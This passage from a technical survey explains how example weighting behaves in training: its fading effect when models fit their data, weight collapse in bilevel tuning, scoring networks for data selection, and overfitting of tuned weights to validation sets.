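−η Σᵢ wᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so if θ starts at zero, it keeps the form c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ throughout training. When no input is a combination of the others, exactly one θ of this form fits all n labels, so training that brings the loss to zero ends at this θ, whatever the weights. It is the shortest perfect fit, known as the minimum-norm solution, because any other perfect fit equals this θ plus a component at right angles to all the inputs.

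Suppose a linear model has three parameters and two training examples. The first input is (1, 0, 1) with label 1, and the second is (0, 1, 1) with label 0. The minimum-norm solution is θ = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which predicts 1/3 for a test input of (0, 0, 1). With equal weights and a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction reaches 0.333 within ten steps. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.191 after ten steps and reaches 0.333 after a hundred.

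Setting an example's weight to exactly zero can change the trained model even when shrinking the weight to a tiny positive number does not. Without the second example, training ends at θ = (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the test prediction is 0.5. Small changes to positive weights don't change the fully trained model, so the exact hypergradient is zero for every example and gradient descent can't tune the weights here.

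### The same result for classification

Logistic loss never reaches zero. An example's margin m is the model's score multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. Once every margin is positive, making all the parameters larger lowers the loss further, so they grow without limit during training and only their direction can converge. For large margins, the loss on an example with weight w is about w·e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln w)). A weight of 100 therefore acts like subtracting 4.6 from the margin, a fixed amount that matters less as margins grow.

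For example, suppose a negative example is at −1 and a positive one at +1 on a line, and the score is ax + b. Equal weights put the boundary at 0. If the positive example has weight 100 and the loss is exactly e^(−m), b settles at 2.3 while a keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. The boundary is at −b/a, which is −0.30 after 100 units of time (steps multiplied by learning rate) and −0.14 after a million. It approaches 0, the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.

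*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that linear classifiers converge to the same maximum-margin direction under any fixed positive weights, provided a flat boundary can separate the training data. The gap from that direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Weights do affect the speed, and the bound is tightest when they favour the examples nearest the boundary. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why the weights don't change the final direction. A whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating the example that many times, and extra copies of a point don't move the widest gap between the classes.

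### The first experiments on real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that the model labelled "dog" varied with the weights. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, there was no clear link between the two.

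The differently weighted models also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random seed. The higher figure is probably because each weighted prediction was a majority vote of nine runs. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this pattern, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

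When Byrd and Lipton trained a model on fewer images of one class, its predictions were biased towards the other, and upweighting the rarer class did not correct this. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the balanced experiment on a smaller scale with three random seeds, and the differently weighted models converged after about 230 epochs.

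### Generalised reweighting

The theory above covers fixed weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends it to weights that change during training. ERM is empirical risk minimisation, or training with equal weights. A "generalised reweighting" algorithm is any method that gives each example a weight at every step and trains on the weighted loss. Examples include importance weighting, Group DRO and methods that tune weights on validation data while the model trains. The main assumption is that each weight converges to a positive value.

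The argument above applies to linear regression, because a step with new weights is still a combination of the same inputs. Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough. For linear classification with logistic loss, they prove that every method satisfying the assumption converges to the maximum-margin direction.

Close to its starting parameters, a neural network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output. If the network is very wide, its parameters move so little in training that this approximation holds throughout. Zhai and colleagues showed that it also holds while the example weights change, and they set the output layer to zero at the start to avoid a flaw in an earlier proof. For squared loss, if a reweighted network and an equally weighted one are trained from the same start, their outputs at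 any test input differ by at most an amount proportional to width^(−1/4), so making the network sixteen times wider halves the bound.

There is no matching theorem for wide networks with plain logistic loss, because the parameters grow without limit and leave the region where the linear approximation works.

### Why a weak penalty does not help

An L2 penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values makes the final model depend on the example weights. Zhai and colleagues show that this dependence is small unless the penalty also keeps the model from fitting the training data well. For squared loss and a very wide network, if the final training loss is below ε, the regularised model's predictions differ from those of plain training by an amount of order √ε.

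In the two-example model, a stronger penalty makes the test prediction depend more on the weights but worsens the fit to the training data. With a penalty of 0.001 times half the squared length of θ, equal weights give a test prediction of 0.333, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.331. Raising the 0.001 to 0.1 changes these predictions to 0.313 and 0.208. But the model with unequal weights now predicts 0.60 for the first training example, whose label is 1.

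The guarantee for classification is much weaker. The regularised network is only guaranteed to agree with a maximum-margin classifier where that classifier is confident enough, and the required confidence is proportional to 1/√(ln(1/(2ε))), where ε is the training loss. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers that threshold by only about 45%.

Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on only six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With squared loss, plain training, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They still did so with a penalty of 0.1, but a penalty of 10 led to three different models, none of which fitted the data. With logistic loss, the three methods had not quite reached the same parameters after 10 million epochs, because the loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero and training stopped.

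These runs illustrate the proofs but provide little evidence about ordinary networks, which are narrower than the theory needs and whose internal features change a lot during training. The evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments like Byrd and Lipton's, which used class weights chosen in advance.

Zhou and colleagues, however, argue, with a proof for linear models, that generalisation with their tuned weights does not depend much on the size of the network, and MAPLE's large gains on CIFARMNIST came from training a whole ResNet-18. The two positions may be compatible, because Zhai and colleagues' theorem does not cover weights that reach zero or training that stops before the fit is exact. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy figures alone are not enough to establish whether either explains the gains.

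### Stopping early

Reweighting can help when training stops early because weights change the order in which a model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40, the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70.

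In a simplified model, a two-layer linear network with squared loss, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, learning to tell the rare classes apart takes about √R times as long as learning to tell the common ones apart. For R = 10, that is about three times as long. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size remove this delay but don't change the solution that training eventually reaches.

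*Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (2025) likewise proves that, under certain conditions, training reaches the global minimum faster when examples are weighted by their current loss than when they are weighted equally.

Early stopping also improved test accuracy when Wang, Chatterji and colleagues used importance weights on two image tasks. But it is not a reliable fix, since Zhai and colleagues cite large benchmark comparisons in which reweighting methods mostly failed to beat plain training even with early stopping.

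Weights learned during training can also become nearly uniform. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier and a weighting model together on the same training loss. The weights at first favoured examples near the boundary, then flattened towards a constant. *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025), which tunes a weight per example for a model that scores steps of reasoning, reports something similar in a bilevel set-up. The weights barely differed between examples when the training set had 1,000 or 10,000 examples, but varied widely when it had 100,000. Small sets are easier to fit exactly, so interpolation is a possible cause, though the paper attributes the failure at 1,000 to the small amount of data and did not test this explanation.

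### Strong regularisation

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the theory, because dropout doesn't stop the parameters from growing. Vo saw the same pattern with balanced classes, but with imbalanced training data neither the weights nor the added penalty helped.

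According to Zhai and colleagues, worst-group accuracy stayed high in earlier Group DRO experiments with a large penalty, but training accuracy dropped markedly. The effect of a given set of weights also depends on the strength of the penalty, so a practitioner has to tune the two together.

### Changing the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the logistic loss and replace it with one that falls like 1/m for large margins m. In the two-point example, a weight of 100 then makes the positive example's margin about 4.6 times (100^(1/3)) the other's, however long training lasts. The boundary settles near −0.65 instead of drifting back to 0.

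The cube root also explains why, in their theorem, two classes with an imbalance of τ to 1 require a weight of about τ³ on the rare class, far above the usual importance weight of τ. With the larger weight, test error on balanced classes goes to zero in a high-dimensional setting where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more.

They tested the new loss on cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance and on a 2% sample of CelebA, and kept training after the models reached 100% training accuracy. Importance weights had little effect with the standard loss but gave significant gains with the new one, which had up to 9 points higher test accuracy than the weighted standard loss. This is the most direct evidence that weights can matter in a deep network that interpolates. The new loss's advantage over other methods is less clear. On cats and dogs, an existing loss that adjusts the scores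 for each class did 2 points better after extensive tuning, and discarding examples from the larger groups was a strong baseline.

Bilevel tuning can also adjust the loss function. Zhai and colleagues cite AutoBalance, which tunes per-class adjustments to the model's scores instead of sample weights.

### Having too few parameters to fit everything

When the model can't separate the data, the weights still affect it however long it trains. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the weights then determine the part of the solution that concerns the overlapping examples.

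Retraining only the last layer leaves few parameters free, so reweighting can still change the model. Qiao and colleagues add the condition that the reweighted examples be new to the network. If the network has already fitted them, its features separate them too well for reweighting to make much difference to the last layer.

The effect also weakens gradually, before the model can fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a linear classifier with δ parameters per training example, trained with squared loss on two bell-curve clusters. If the rare class makes up a share π of the data, the weight on it that equalises the two classes' errors is

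r + (r − 1) δ/(2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π

When the rare class makes up 20% of the data, r is 4, which is the usual importance weight. The formula gives a weight of 4.2 at δ = 0.02, 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. From δ = 0.4 upwards, no finite weight balances the errors. Tests on CelebA photographs showed the same trend, with smaller retraining sets needing larger weights.

### Why single-pass pre-training is a different case

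Zhai and colleagues' results require the training loss to approach zero, which doesn't happen when a language model is pre-trained on one pass through its data. The model has not yet trained on the text in each batch, so its loss there estimates its loss on new text. That loss stays well above zero because even a very good model can't predict every next word with certainty. Sample weights therefore still affect which kinds of text the model predicts better, as they do for a model too simple to fit all its training data.

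In the closest experiment, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, which usually takes 3 or 4 epochs. The effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, so it would still be strong at the normal stopping point. The weights are more likely to lose their effect when a run repeats a small data source many times, or fine-tunes a large model for many epochs on a few thousand examples.

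## Why do learned weights often collapse onto a few examples?

Even when the weights affect the trained model, gradient descent often finds bad weights. It can move nearly all the weight onto a few examples, so that the model trains on a tiny part of the data. This failure is known as weight collapse.

### Competition for a fixed total

Dividing the weights by their sum S makes the examples compete. Let aᵢ, the alignment of example i, be the dot product of its gradient with the validation gradient, and let ā be the average alignment in the batch under the current weights. With one-step lookahead, gradient descent changes wᵢ at a rate proportional to

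(aᵢ − ā)/S

The weighted average alignment, ā, rises as weight moves to the examples above it, so other examples can fall below it. Suppose three examples have alignments 3, 2 and 1. With equal weights, ā is 2, so the first example gains weight, the second keeps the same weight and the third loses weight. Once the weights reach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ā is 2.3 and the second example starts to lose weight too, although training on it would still lower the validation loss. If the alignments never change, the first example eventually gets all the weight.

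Normally the alignments change, because the model responds to the new weights. In the earlier one-parameter example, B's weight settles at 0.8 if the model retrains after every weight update. If θ is frozen at 0.5, mirror descent with a step size of 1 multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by 1.35 at every step. B has 95% of the weight after ten steps and 99.99% after thirty. Collapse is therefore likely when the weights change much faster than the model's parameters.

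### Updating the model and the weights together

Ivanova and Ablin compared two ways of solving the bilevel problem. The exact method fully retrains the model before each update to the example weights. The warm-started method, which is more usual in practice, alternates one training step with one step on the example weights.

They compared the exact and warm-started methods on their two-cluster regression problem, where only one cluster is relevant to the outer set. The model is small enough that a formula gives the exact solution. The exact method moved nearly all the weight to the relevant cluster and spread it almost evenly across that cluster's points. The warm-started method left only a few points with any weight, so its estimate of the linear rule was worse. A larger step size on the weights made the problem worse.

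The weights collapsed in the same way when Ivanova and Ablin computed them from unrestricted numbers instead of using mirror descent, so mirror descent was not the cause. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the weights were concentrated on the right cluster but still spread over many points, so a model fully trained on them would have done well. But the model was still adjusting to the weights, and they had collapsed by the time it caught up.

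Two theorems describe the extremes, for training in continuous time with strongly convex losses. If the weights move very slowly compared with the model, the warm-started method follows the same path as the exact one. If they move very fast, the model in effect trains on whatever weights the frozen model would lead to, provided those weights settle down at all. (In some simulations they oscillated.)

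Those final weights are sparse because, with the model frozen, they stop moving only when all the examples still in use have the same hypergradient, and in general at most p examples can, where p is the number of model parameters. Example i's hypergradient is −∇ℓᵢ · v, where v is a list of p numbers, one for each parameter. Requiring m examples to have the same value sets m equations for those p numbers, which in general have no solution if m is larger than p. In the two-parameter regression, at most two of the 500 points can therefore keep any weight. In simulations with five examples and three parameters, most random starts left just one example with any weight. If the loss has the same curvature on every example, the example with the highest score ends up with all the weight, barring ties.

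The limit of p examples means little for a neural network with more parameters than training examples. Neural networks' training losses also aren't strongly convex, so these theorems describe a mechanism but don't predict how far a large model's weights will collapse.

Earlier proofs that warm-started methods converge don't rule out this collapse. They require the weights to change more slowly than a limit that is hard to compute, and they guarantee only that the hypergradient goes to zero, which is also true at several sparse weightings.

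### How fast the weights can move

Ivanova and Ablin replaced 90% of the labels on 8,000 handwritten digits with wrong ones, leaving 800 correctly labelled, and tuned one weight per image for a linear classifier. They varied the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's.

With a very low ratio, the weights barely moved in 12,000 steps and accuracy was about 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. With ratios from 0.1 to 100, the weights separated the 800 clean images from the others, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the clean images alone. Above 100, the weights became sparse and accuracy fell, until at the highest ratios a single image had all the weight.

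Even then, accuracy was much higher than training on one image alone would give, because the model had learned from the other images before they lost their weight. The accuracy of a jointly trained model can therefore hide collapse. Training a new model from scratch with the final example weights would reveal it.

### Collapse in scoring networks

Du, Zhao and Li found in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* that a scoring network only reduces this collapse, although it might be expected to prevent it by giving similar examples similar weights.

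The first proof covers separate weights. If the alignments stay constant and one example has strictly the highest alignment, that example's share of the weight goes to 1. This takes a finite time if weights can reach zero. If the weights have a positive minimum, the share held by all the other examples shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is training time, so it halves each time t grows eightfold.

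Real alignments are not constant, because as the model fits the winning example, that example's gradient shrinks and so does its alignment. The output of a scoring network also varies smoothly between examples. In Du, Zhao and Li's experiments, the largest weight in a batch of 64 or 256 reached between 5% and 25% of the total. If one example in a batch of 64 has 25% of the weight, the batch is equivalent to at most 14 equally weighted examples. The average weight before normalisation also fell during training, which is consistent with the theorem.

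When a few examples dominate, the scoring network is harder to train because its gradient depends heavily on which of them are in the batch. A smaller sum S makes this worse, because the gradient's sensitivity to the largest weight grows like 1/S². Du, Zhao and Li measured the signal-to-noise ratio of each network's gradient, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance across batches. The scoring network's ratio was about a tenth of the classifier's.

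Their main remedy is a larger batch, which raises S and so reduces each example's share of the total. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, so it suggests but doesn't prove that larger batches help. The measurements do show an improvement.

They also changed the network's input from an image's pixels or training loss to features such as the image's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training and validation sets, its distance from the centre of its class, and how often an earlier classifier learned and then forgot it.

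Du, Zhao and Li tested this on 15 image-classification tasks from four benchmarks. The training sets mixed real and synthetic images, and the validation images came from the target distribution. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.26% |
| Best alternative method | 70.86% |
| New features, batch of 1,024 | 73.75% |
| New features, batch of 256 | 72.68% |
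| New features, batch of 64 | 70.96% |
| Training loss as the only input, batch of 1,024 | 69.85% |
| Raw pixels as input, batch of 1,024 | 68.20% |

The gain was 5.49 percentage points over equal weights and 2.89 over the best alternative, which trained a classifier on the validation images and used it to discard the least convincing 5% of training images. In this test, the features mattered more than the batch size. The new features gave about half the gain even with a batch of 64, while a large batch with raw pixels gave none.

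These gains depend on a fairly large validation set. For the Waterbirds benchmark, it had 1,439 images, more than the 1,139 real images in the training set. The comparison did not include a classifier trained on both sets.

### Why longer training can make a scoring network worse

ScaleBiO compares a copy of the model trained on the weighted data, u, with a copy that the validation data also influence, θ. In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Yang and Li used ScaleBiO's objective to train a scoring network and found that the network got worse the longer it trained.

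Let Δᵢ be example i's loss under u minus its loss under θ. A large Δᵢ means the validation data made the model better at that example. With normalised weights, the ScaleBiO objective pushes wᵢ up in proportion to (Δᵢ − Δ̄)/S, where Δ̄ is the weighted average of the Δᵢ. The examples compete as before, with Δᵢ in place of the alignment. If both language models are fully trained and fixed before the scoring network starts, the Δᵢ are exactly constant, as the theorem requires.

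Early in training, good examples have clearly higher weights than bad ones. Later, nearly all the weights, for good and bad examples alike, are close to the minimum, and the ranking is no longer meaningful. In a simulation with four examples, one weight rose at first, then fell as the largest weight increased its lead.

Du, Yang and Li tested this on a mixture of 2,575 school mathematics problems and 1,125 unsafe examples, each pairing a harmful request with a harmful reply, so they knew which examples should score low. The validation set had 100 harmful requests with refusals. After tuning, they measured accuracy as the share of the 1,125 lowest-scoring examples that were unsafe, which would be about 30% for random scores. With the ScaleBiO objective, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell to around 60%, both on this mixture and on a separate one that the network had not seen.

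Their replacement, pointwise value matching, trains the network to predict Δᵢ directly by minimising the average of (score − Δᵢ)². Each example has its own target, so one example's gain no longer causes another's loss. Accuracy reached 98.58% on the mixture used for tuning and 97.96% on the unseen one.

Value matching also makes the network less dependent on the easiest clue. Under its squared error, a clue stops influencing training once the network has used it, because the remaining errors no longer depend on it. The ScaleBiO objective keeps pushing the network towards the easiest clue throughout training. Du, Yang and Li prove this for a linear scoring network. They then added misleading clues that indicated which examples were unsafe in the tuning data but indicated the opposite in the unseen data. Late in training, accuracy on the unseen data was 85.0% with value matching and 46.3% with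 the ScaleBiO objective, when both used the same fixed language models.

With this change, the scoring network learns only which examples should gain weight at the start, because Δᵢ is, up to sign and a constant factor, ScaleBiO's estimate of the hypergradient at equal weights. The method never retrains the language model to check whether those examples should still gain weight later, so two near-duplicates would both get high scores even if the second adds little.

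### Scoring data that played no part in tuning

Du, Yang and Li also ran several tests of whether the network can score new data. In one, they tuned a network on one of two instruction data sets, Alpaca or Dolly, and used it to find examples in either set that would make a language model less safe. They fine-tuned models on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and measured how often the models then gave unsafe replies to harmful requests. A higher rate means the network was better at finding harmful data. The table gives averages over three language models and three safety benchmarks.

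| How the examples were chosen | Same data set as in tuning | Other data set |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring network, value matching | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Scoring network, ScaleBiO objective | 32.7% | 23.9% |
| At random | 29.3% | 29.3% |

On new data, the network trained with the ScaleBiO objective did worse than random choice, while value matching lost only about 5 points. For one of the three models, the network trained to predict Δᵢ even did better than ranking examples directly by Δᵢ (59.2% compared with 41.0%), possibly because the network averages out noise in the individual values.

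A network tuned with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters also worked for one with 7 billion. On new data it reached 44.8%, compared with 53.5% using the larger model throughout, and tuning with the smaller model was about six times faster.

In another test, Du, Yang and Li tuned the network on 50,000 instruction examples and used it to select from the full set of 197,000. On school mathematics, a model fine-tuned on the selected examples averaged 23.9%, compared with 15.2% for random selection and 21.3% for the best existing method. On a programming test, the gain over random selection was only 1.1 percentage points, equivalent to fewer than two of its 148 problems.

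### When the hypergradient is a poor guide

Tuning can also fail without competition, because in many standard training set-ups the trained model doesn't respond smoothly to the example weights. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) explains that if training is smooth, doubling a small increase in one example's weight should roughly double the change in the model's loss.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested exact hypergradients under smooth training by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random seed, and comparing the resulting losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. Existing methods reached only 0.25 for the classifier.

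Engstrom and colleagues devised a measure of smoothness that needs only three training runs and no hypergradients. They pick a random direction in which to change the training set-up, then train once at the starting point, once a small step along that direction and once two steps along it. Each model parameter scores +1 if the second step moved it the same way as the first, and −1 if not. The average of these scores, weighted by how far each parameter moved overall, is what they call metasmoothness, and it runs from −1 to 1.

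Suppose a model has three parameters. The two steps move the first by 0.3 and 0.2, the second by 0.1 and −0.3, and the third by −0.2 and −0.1. The overall movements have sizes 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Only the second parameter reversed direction, so the score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6.

To make training smoother, they also used larger batches and replaced max pooling with average pooling. Hypergradients changed the validation loss more effectively in set-ups that scored higher. The scores came from small changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images, so they are indirect evidence about changes to sample weights.

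The smoother set-up may only be needed during tuning. Engstrom and colleagues used hypergradients to alter 2.5% of a training set in order to harm the classifier as much as possible. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 78% in the smooth set-up used for tuning, and from 92.8% to 82.6% in a standard one. Most of the effect carried over, although this was a deliberate attack on a small model.

Hypergradients are harder to compute over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and computed hypergradients for blocks of training text. In a model with 86 million parameters, the running gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step of the backward pass. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point value, about 3 × 10³⁸, after roughly 20,000 steps. The run had 30,518 steps, and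 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Limiting the size of the running gradient made every score finite, but the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing data was about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from chance. Hypergradients through 100-step windows gave correlations of 0.86–0.99 in a model with 152 million parameters, but 400-step windows gave −0.08 in the smaller model.

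Even accurate scores can be specific to one run. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between rankings of the same blocks under different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, but the kinds of data with the largest effects, such as worked arithmetic examples, were the same in each run. This favours tuning weights for groups of examples, or for features that a scoring network can recognise, if the weights will be reused in later training runs.

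### Signs of collapse and the cost of preventing it

The effective sample size is the easiest warning sign to track, but a fall does not always mean collapse. In the digit experiment, the ideal weights have an effective sample size of 800 out of 8,000, so a drop to 800 is a success but a drop to 10 is not. The value should level off in a healthy run, but it keeps falling under collapse. With a scoring network, other signs are that all the weights shrink towards the minimum and that the ranking of known good and bad examples gets worse with more training. Hypergradients that are infinite, or that change sign after tiny changes to the weights, suggest a lack of smoothness rather than collapse.

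One remedy is to stop tuning before the weights collapse and retrain the model using the weights from that point, but it is difficult to choose when to stop. In Calian and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a scoring network depended on how many updates it had received. The benefit was most consistent when they tuned the network with eight language models side by side.

Another way to limit collapse is to penalise weights for moving away from a starting distribution, usually equal weights. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses a penalty of strength τ, which makes each weight proportional to its starting weight times exp(−score/τ), where lower scores are better. If two examples start with equal weights and their scores differ by 1, the better one gets 2.7 times the weight of the other at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times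 at τ = 0.1.

If the hypergradients are constant, k steps of mirror descent with step size β give the same weights as this penalty with τ = 1/(kβ), so stopping early works like the penalty. Pulling weights towards equality can leave too much weight on near-duplicates, so *DRIVE* (2026), a method for weighting fine-tuning data, combines this pull with a term that favours unusual examples.

| Remedy | Cost |
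|---|---|
| Move the weights more slowly | For the digits, the slowest ratio that worked took about 1,000 times as long to converge as the fastest |
| Stop early and retrain | A search for the stopping point, and another training run |
| Penalise distance from equal weights | Another setting to tune, and bad examples keep some weight |
| Use larger batches | More memory; Du, Zhao and Li's method fits on one workstation graphics processor with a batch of 256, but worked best with 1,024 |
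| Match a value for each example | Training two language models first, which still took 13.4 hours against 59.8 for ScaleBiO with one weight per example |
| Make training smoother | Usually a little accuracy; in Lee and colleagues' smaller model, stronger damping of the optimiser prevented it from learning arithmetic at all |
| Differentiate through short windows | No information about effects that take longer to appear |

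## How far can a validation set be trusted as the target?

Gradient descent can fit the weights to chance features of the validation examples even when the weights stay well spread out. Suppose a model predicts a single number, and 1,000 training labels and 100 validation labels come from the same distribution with noise variance σ². The average of the validation labels minimises validation loss, and some weighting of the training labels will almost always produce that average. Tuning the weights until validation loss reaches its minimum gives an expected squared error of σ²/100 relative to the true mean, ten times the σ²/1,000 from equal weights.

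Compared with equal weights, tuning lowers the model's average squared loss on the validation examples from 1.001σ² to 0.99σ², but raises it on new examples from 1.001σ² to 1.01σ². Someone watching only the validation loss would miss the increase. The validation labels have in effect become training labels for the weights, so an unbiased estimate of the loss on new examples needs a test set that was not used to choose the weights or decide when to stop tuning.

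### How quickly tuned weights overfit

*Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the gap between the validation loss and the loss on new examples from the validation distribution, even if the training data come from a different distribution. If swapping one validation example for another never changes the expected loss on any example by more than β, the expected gap is at most β.

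They compared two ways of searching. Random search, which they call cross-validation, trains a model on each of T weightings fixed in advance and keeps the one with the lowest loss on m validation examples. Its expected gap is at most

s √(ln T / 2m)

where s is the range of the loss. With s = 1, 200 validation examples and 1,000 weightings, this is 0.13. Halving it takes four times as many validation examples, but trying a million weightings raises it only to 0.19.

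The other search uses unrolling. Each of its T updates to the weights trains the model for K steps from the same starting point, then differentiates back through all K steps. The bound now shrinks like 1/m, so doubling the validation set halves it. But it also grows like T^κ, for some κ between 0 and 1, and in the worst case exponentially with K. With convex training losses it grows only like K², and with strongly convex ones it stops growing with K, because training settles on a single solution that depends on the weights only to a limited degree.

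These bounds are more useful for the trends they show than for their numerical values. If the learning rate times the curvature limit is 0.1, the exponential factor at K = 64 is about 200,000, so the bound guarantees nothing with a few hundred validation examples. The theory also assumes that the steps on the weights shrink over time, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge is not how people usually tune.

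Neither bound depends explicitly on the number of weights. Random search over thousands of weights hardly overfits the validation set because it barely lowers validation loss. With d weights, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between the best of T random tries and the optimum shrinks only as T^(−1/d), so with 2,000 weights, halving that limit takes 2²⁰⁰⁰ times as many tries.

Bao and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 2,000 training images, 200 validation images and 1,000 test images. They gave each training image a wrong label with probability one half and tuned one weight per image for a small neural network. When the numbers of inner steps (K) and outer steps (T) were both large, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. When both were small, the weights were still underfitted. A smaller learning rate for the model delayed the overfitting until about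 1,024 inner steps. Random search did not overfit, but it had a clearly higher validation loss and a worse test loss.

The experiments varied the size of the validation set, from 10 to 1,000, only for random search, where the gap was roughly proportional to 1/√m, as predicted. Only the proof therefore supports the 1/m rate for unrolling. In another toy problem, with 10 training points, 2 validation points and four tuned numbers, both searches reached similar validation losses, but unrolling overfitted much more. Tuning only a few numbers therefore does not guarantee protection against overfitting when the validation set is tiny.

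Penalties helped in most runs. In the digit experiment, each weight is the sigmoid of an unrestricted number, so penalising the size of those numbers pulls every weight towards 0.5, which amounts to equal weighting. Ordinary weight decay on the model's parameters also reduced overfitting. Both penalties together were usually slightly worse than the better one alone, and too strong a penalty could make training unstable.

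Another safeguard is to restrict which weightings the search can reach. In the single-number example, suppose the 1,000 training labels come from two sources of 500, with one weight per source. The model's number must then lie between the two source averages, so its expected squared error stays below 0.004σ² however long the search runs, compared with 0.01σ² when each label has its own weight. A scoring network imposes a softer restriction, since it tends to give similar examples similar weights. A large network can still overfit, which can be checked by having it score examples that were not used in tuning.

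### Why not train on the validation examples?

In the single-number example, averaging all 1,100 labels gives an error of σ²/1,100, which is lower than the error from weighting the training labels equally or from tuning their weights. Validation examples are correctly labelled and come from the target, so they are often the most valuable training data.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, made this comparison on eight English-language data sets for tasks such as classifying news topics and finding names in text. The training labels were "weak", meaning they came from heuristic rules or similar cheap sources, but each data set also had a clean validation set. Several methods use the clean set to cope with the bad labels, including the one-step reweighting of Ren and colleagues. Fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa directly on the validation set, without the weakly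 labelled data, did better than all of these methods in almost every case.

Some of those validation sets had thousands of examples, so Zhu and colleagues also tried much smaller ones. They compared fine-tuning with COSINE, one of the best of the other methods, which uses the clean examples only to select a model. COSINE was ahead with fewer than five clean examples per class. On three of the four text-classification tasks, a light form of fine-tuning overtook it with ten per class. On the hardest name-finding task, fine-tuning needed 400 sentences, about 0.3% of the weakly labelled data. The other methods gained little from more than about 30 validation examples per class.

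The strongest simple baseline fine-tuned first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. The sophisticated methods barely beat it, even when they too finished by training on the clean examples. *Stronger Than You Think*, a 2025 follow-up, counts weak supervision as useful only when a model that uses the weak labels significantly outperforms one trained on the validation labels alone.

These results come from a pretrained model, which already has good features and needs few examples to adapt. A network trained from scratch on ten images per class would do badly, and that is closer to the situation Ren and colleagues had in mind.

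Jain and colleagues report a case where tuning worked better. They trained on ImageNet and took validation images from one of two harder collections. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network misclassifies. For comparison, they added the same kind of images to the training set.

| Training method | ImageNet test (R experiment) | ImageNet-R test | ImageNet test (A experiment) | ImageNet-A test |
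|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, equal weights | 75.65% | 46.1% | 77.31% | 6.2% |
| Harder images added to training | 74.89% | 47.4% | 77.08% | 6.6% |
| Harder images used for validation | 76.14% | 49.1% | 78.12% | 7.9% |

Using the harder images for validation worked better on every test than adding them to the training set. But ImageNet has 1.3 million images and ImageNet-R has 30,000, so the added images could make up at most about 2% of the enlarged training set. Upweighting them, or fine-tuning on them at the end, would have been a stronger baseline, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the order of training matters.

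One can tune the weights on the validation set and then add its examples to the final training run, as long as a separate test set remains.

### Scoring training data by training on the validation set

Training on the validation set can also show which training examples are useful. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use a symmetry in the one-step hypergradient. A small gradient step on a validation example lowers the loss on a training example by about as much as a step on the training example lowers the loss on the validation example, because both effects depend on the same dot product of gradients. They therefore fine-tune briefly on the validation set and measure how much the loss on each training example changes, instead of taking a trial step on each training example.

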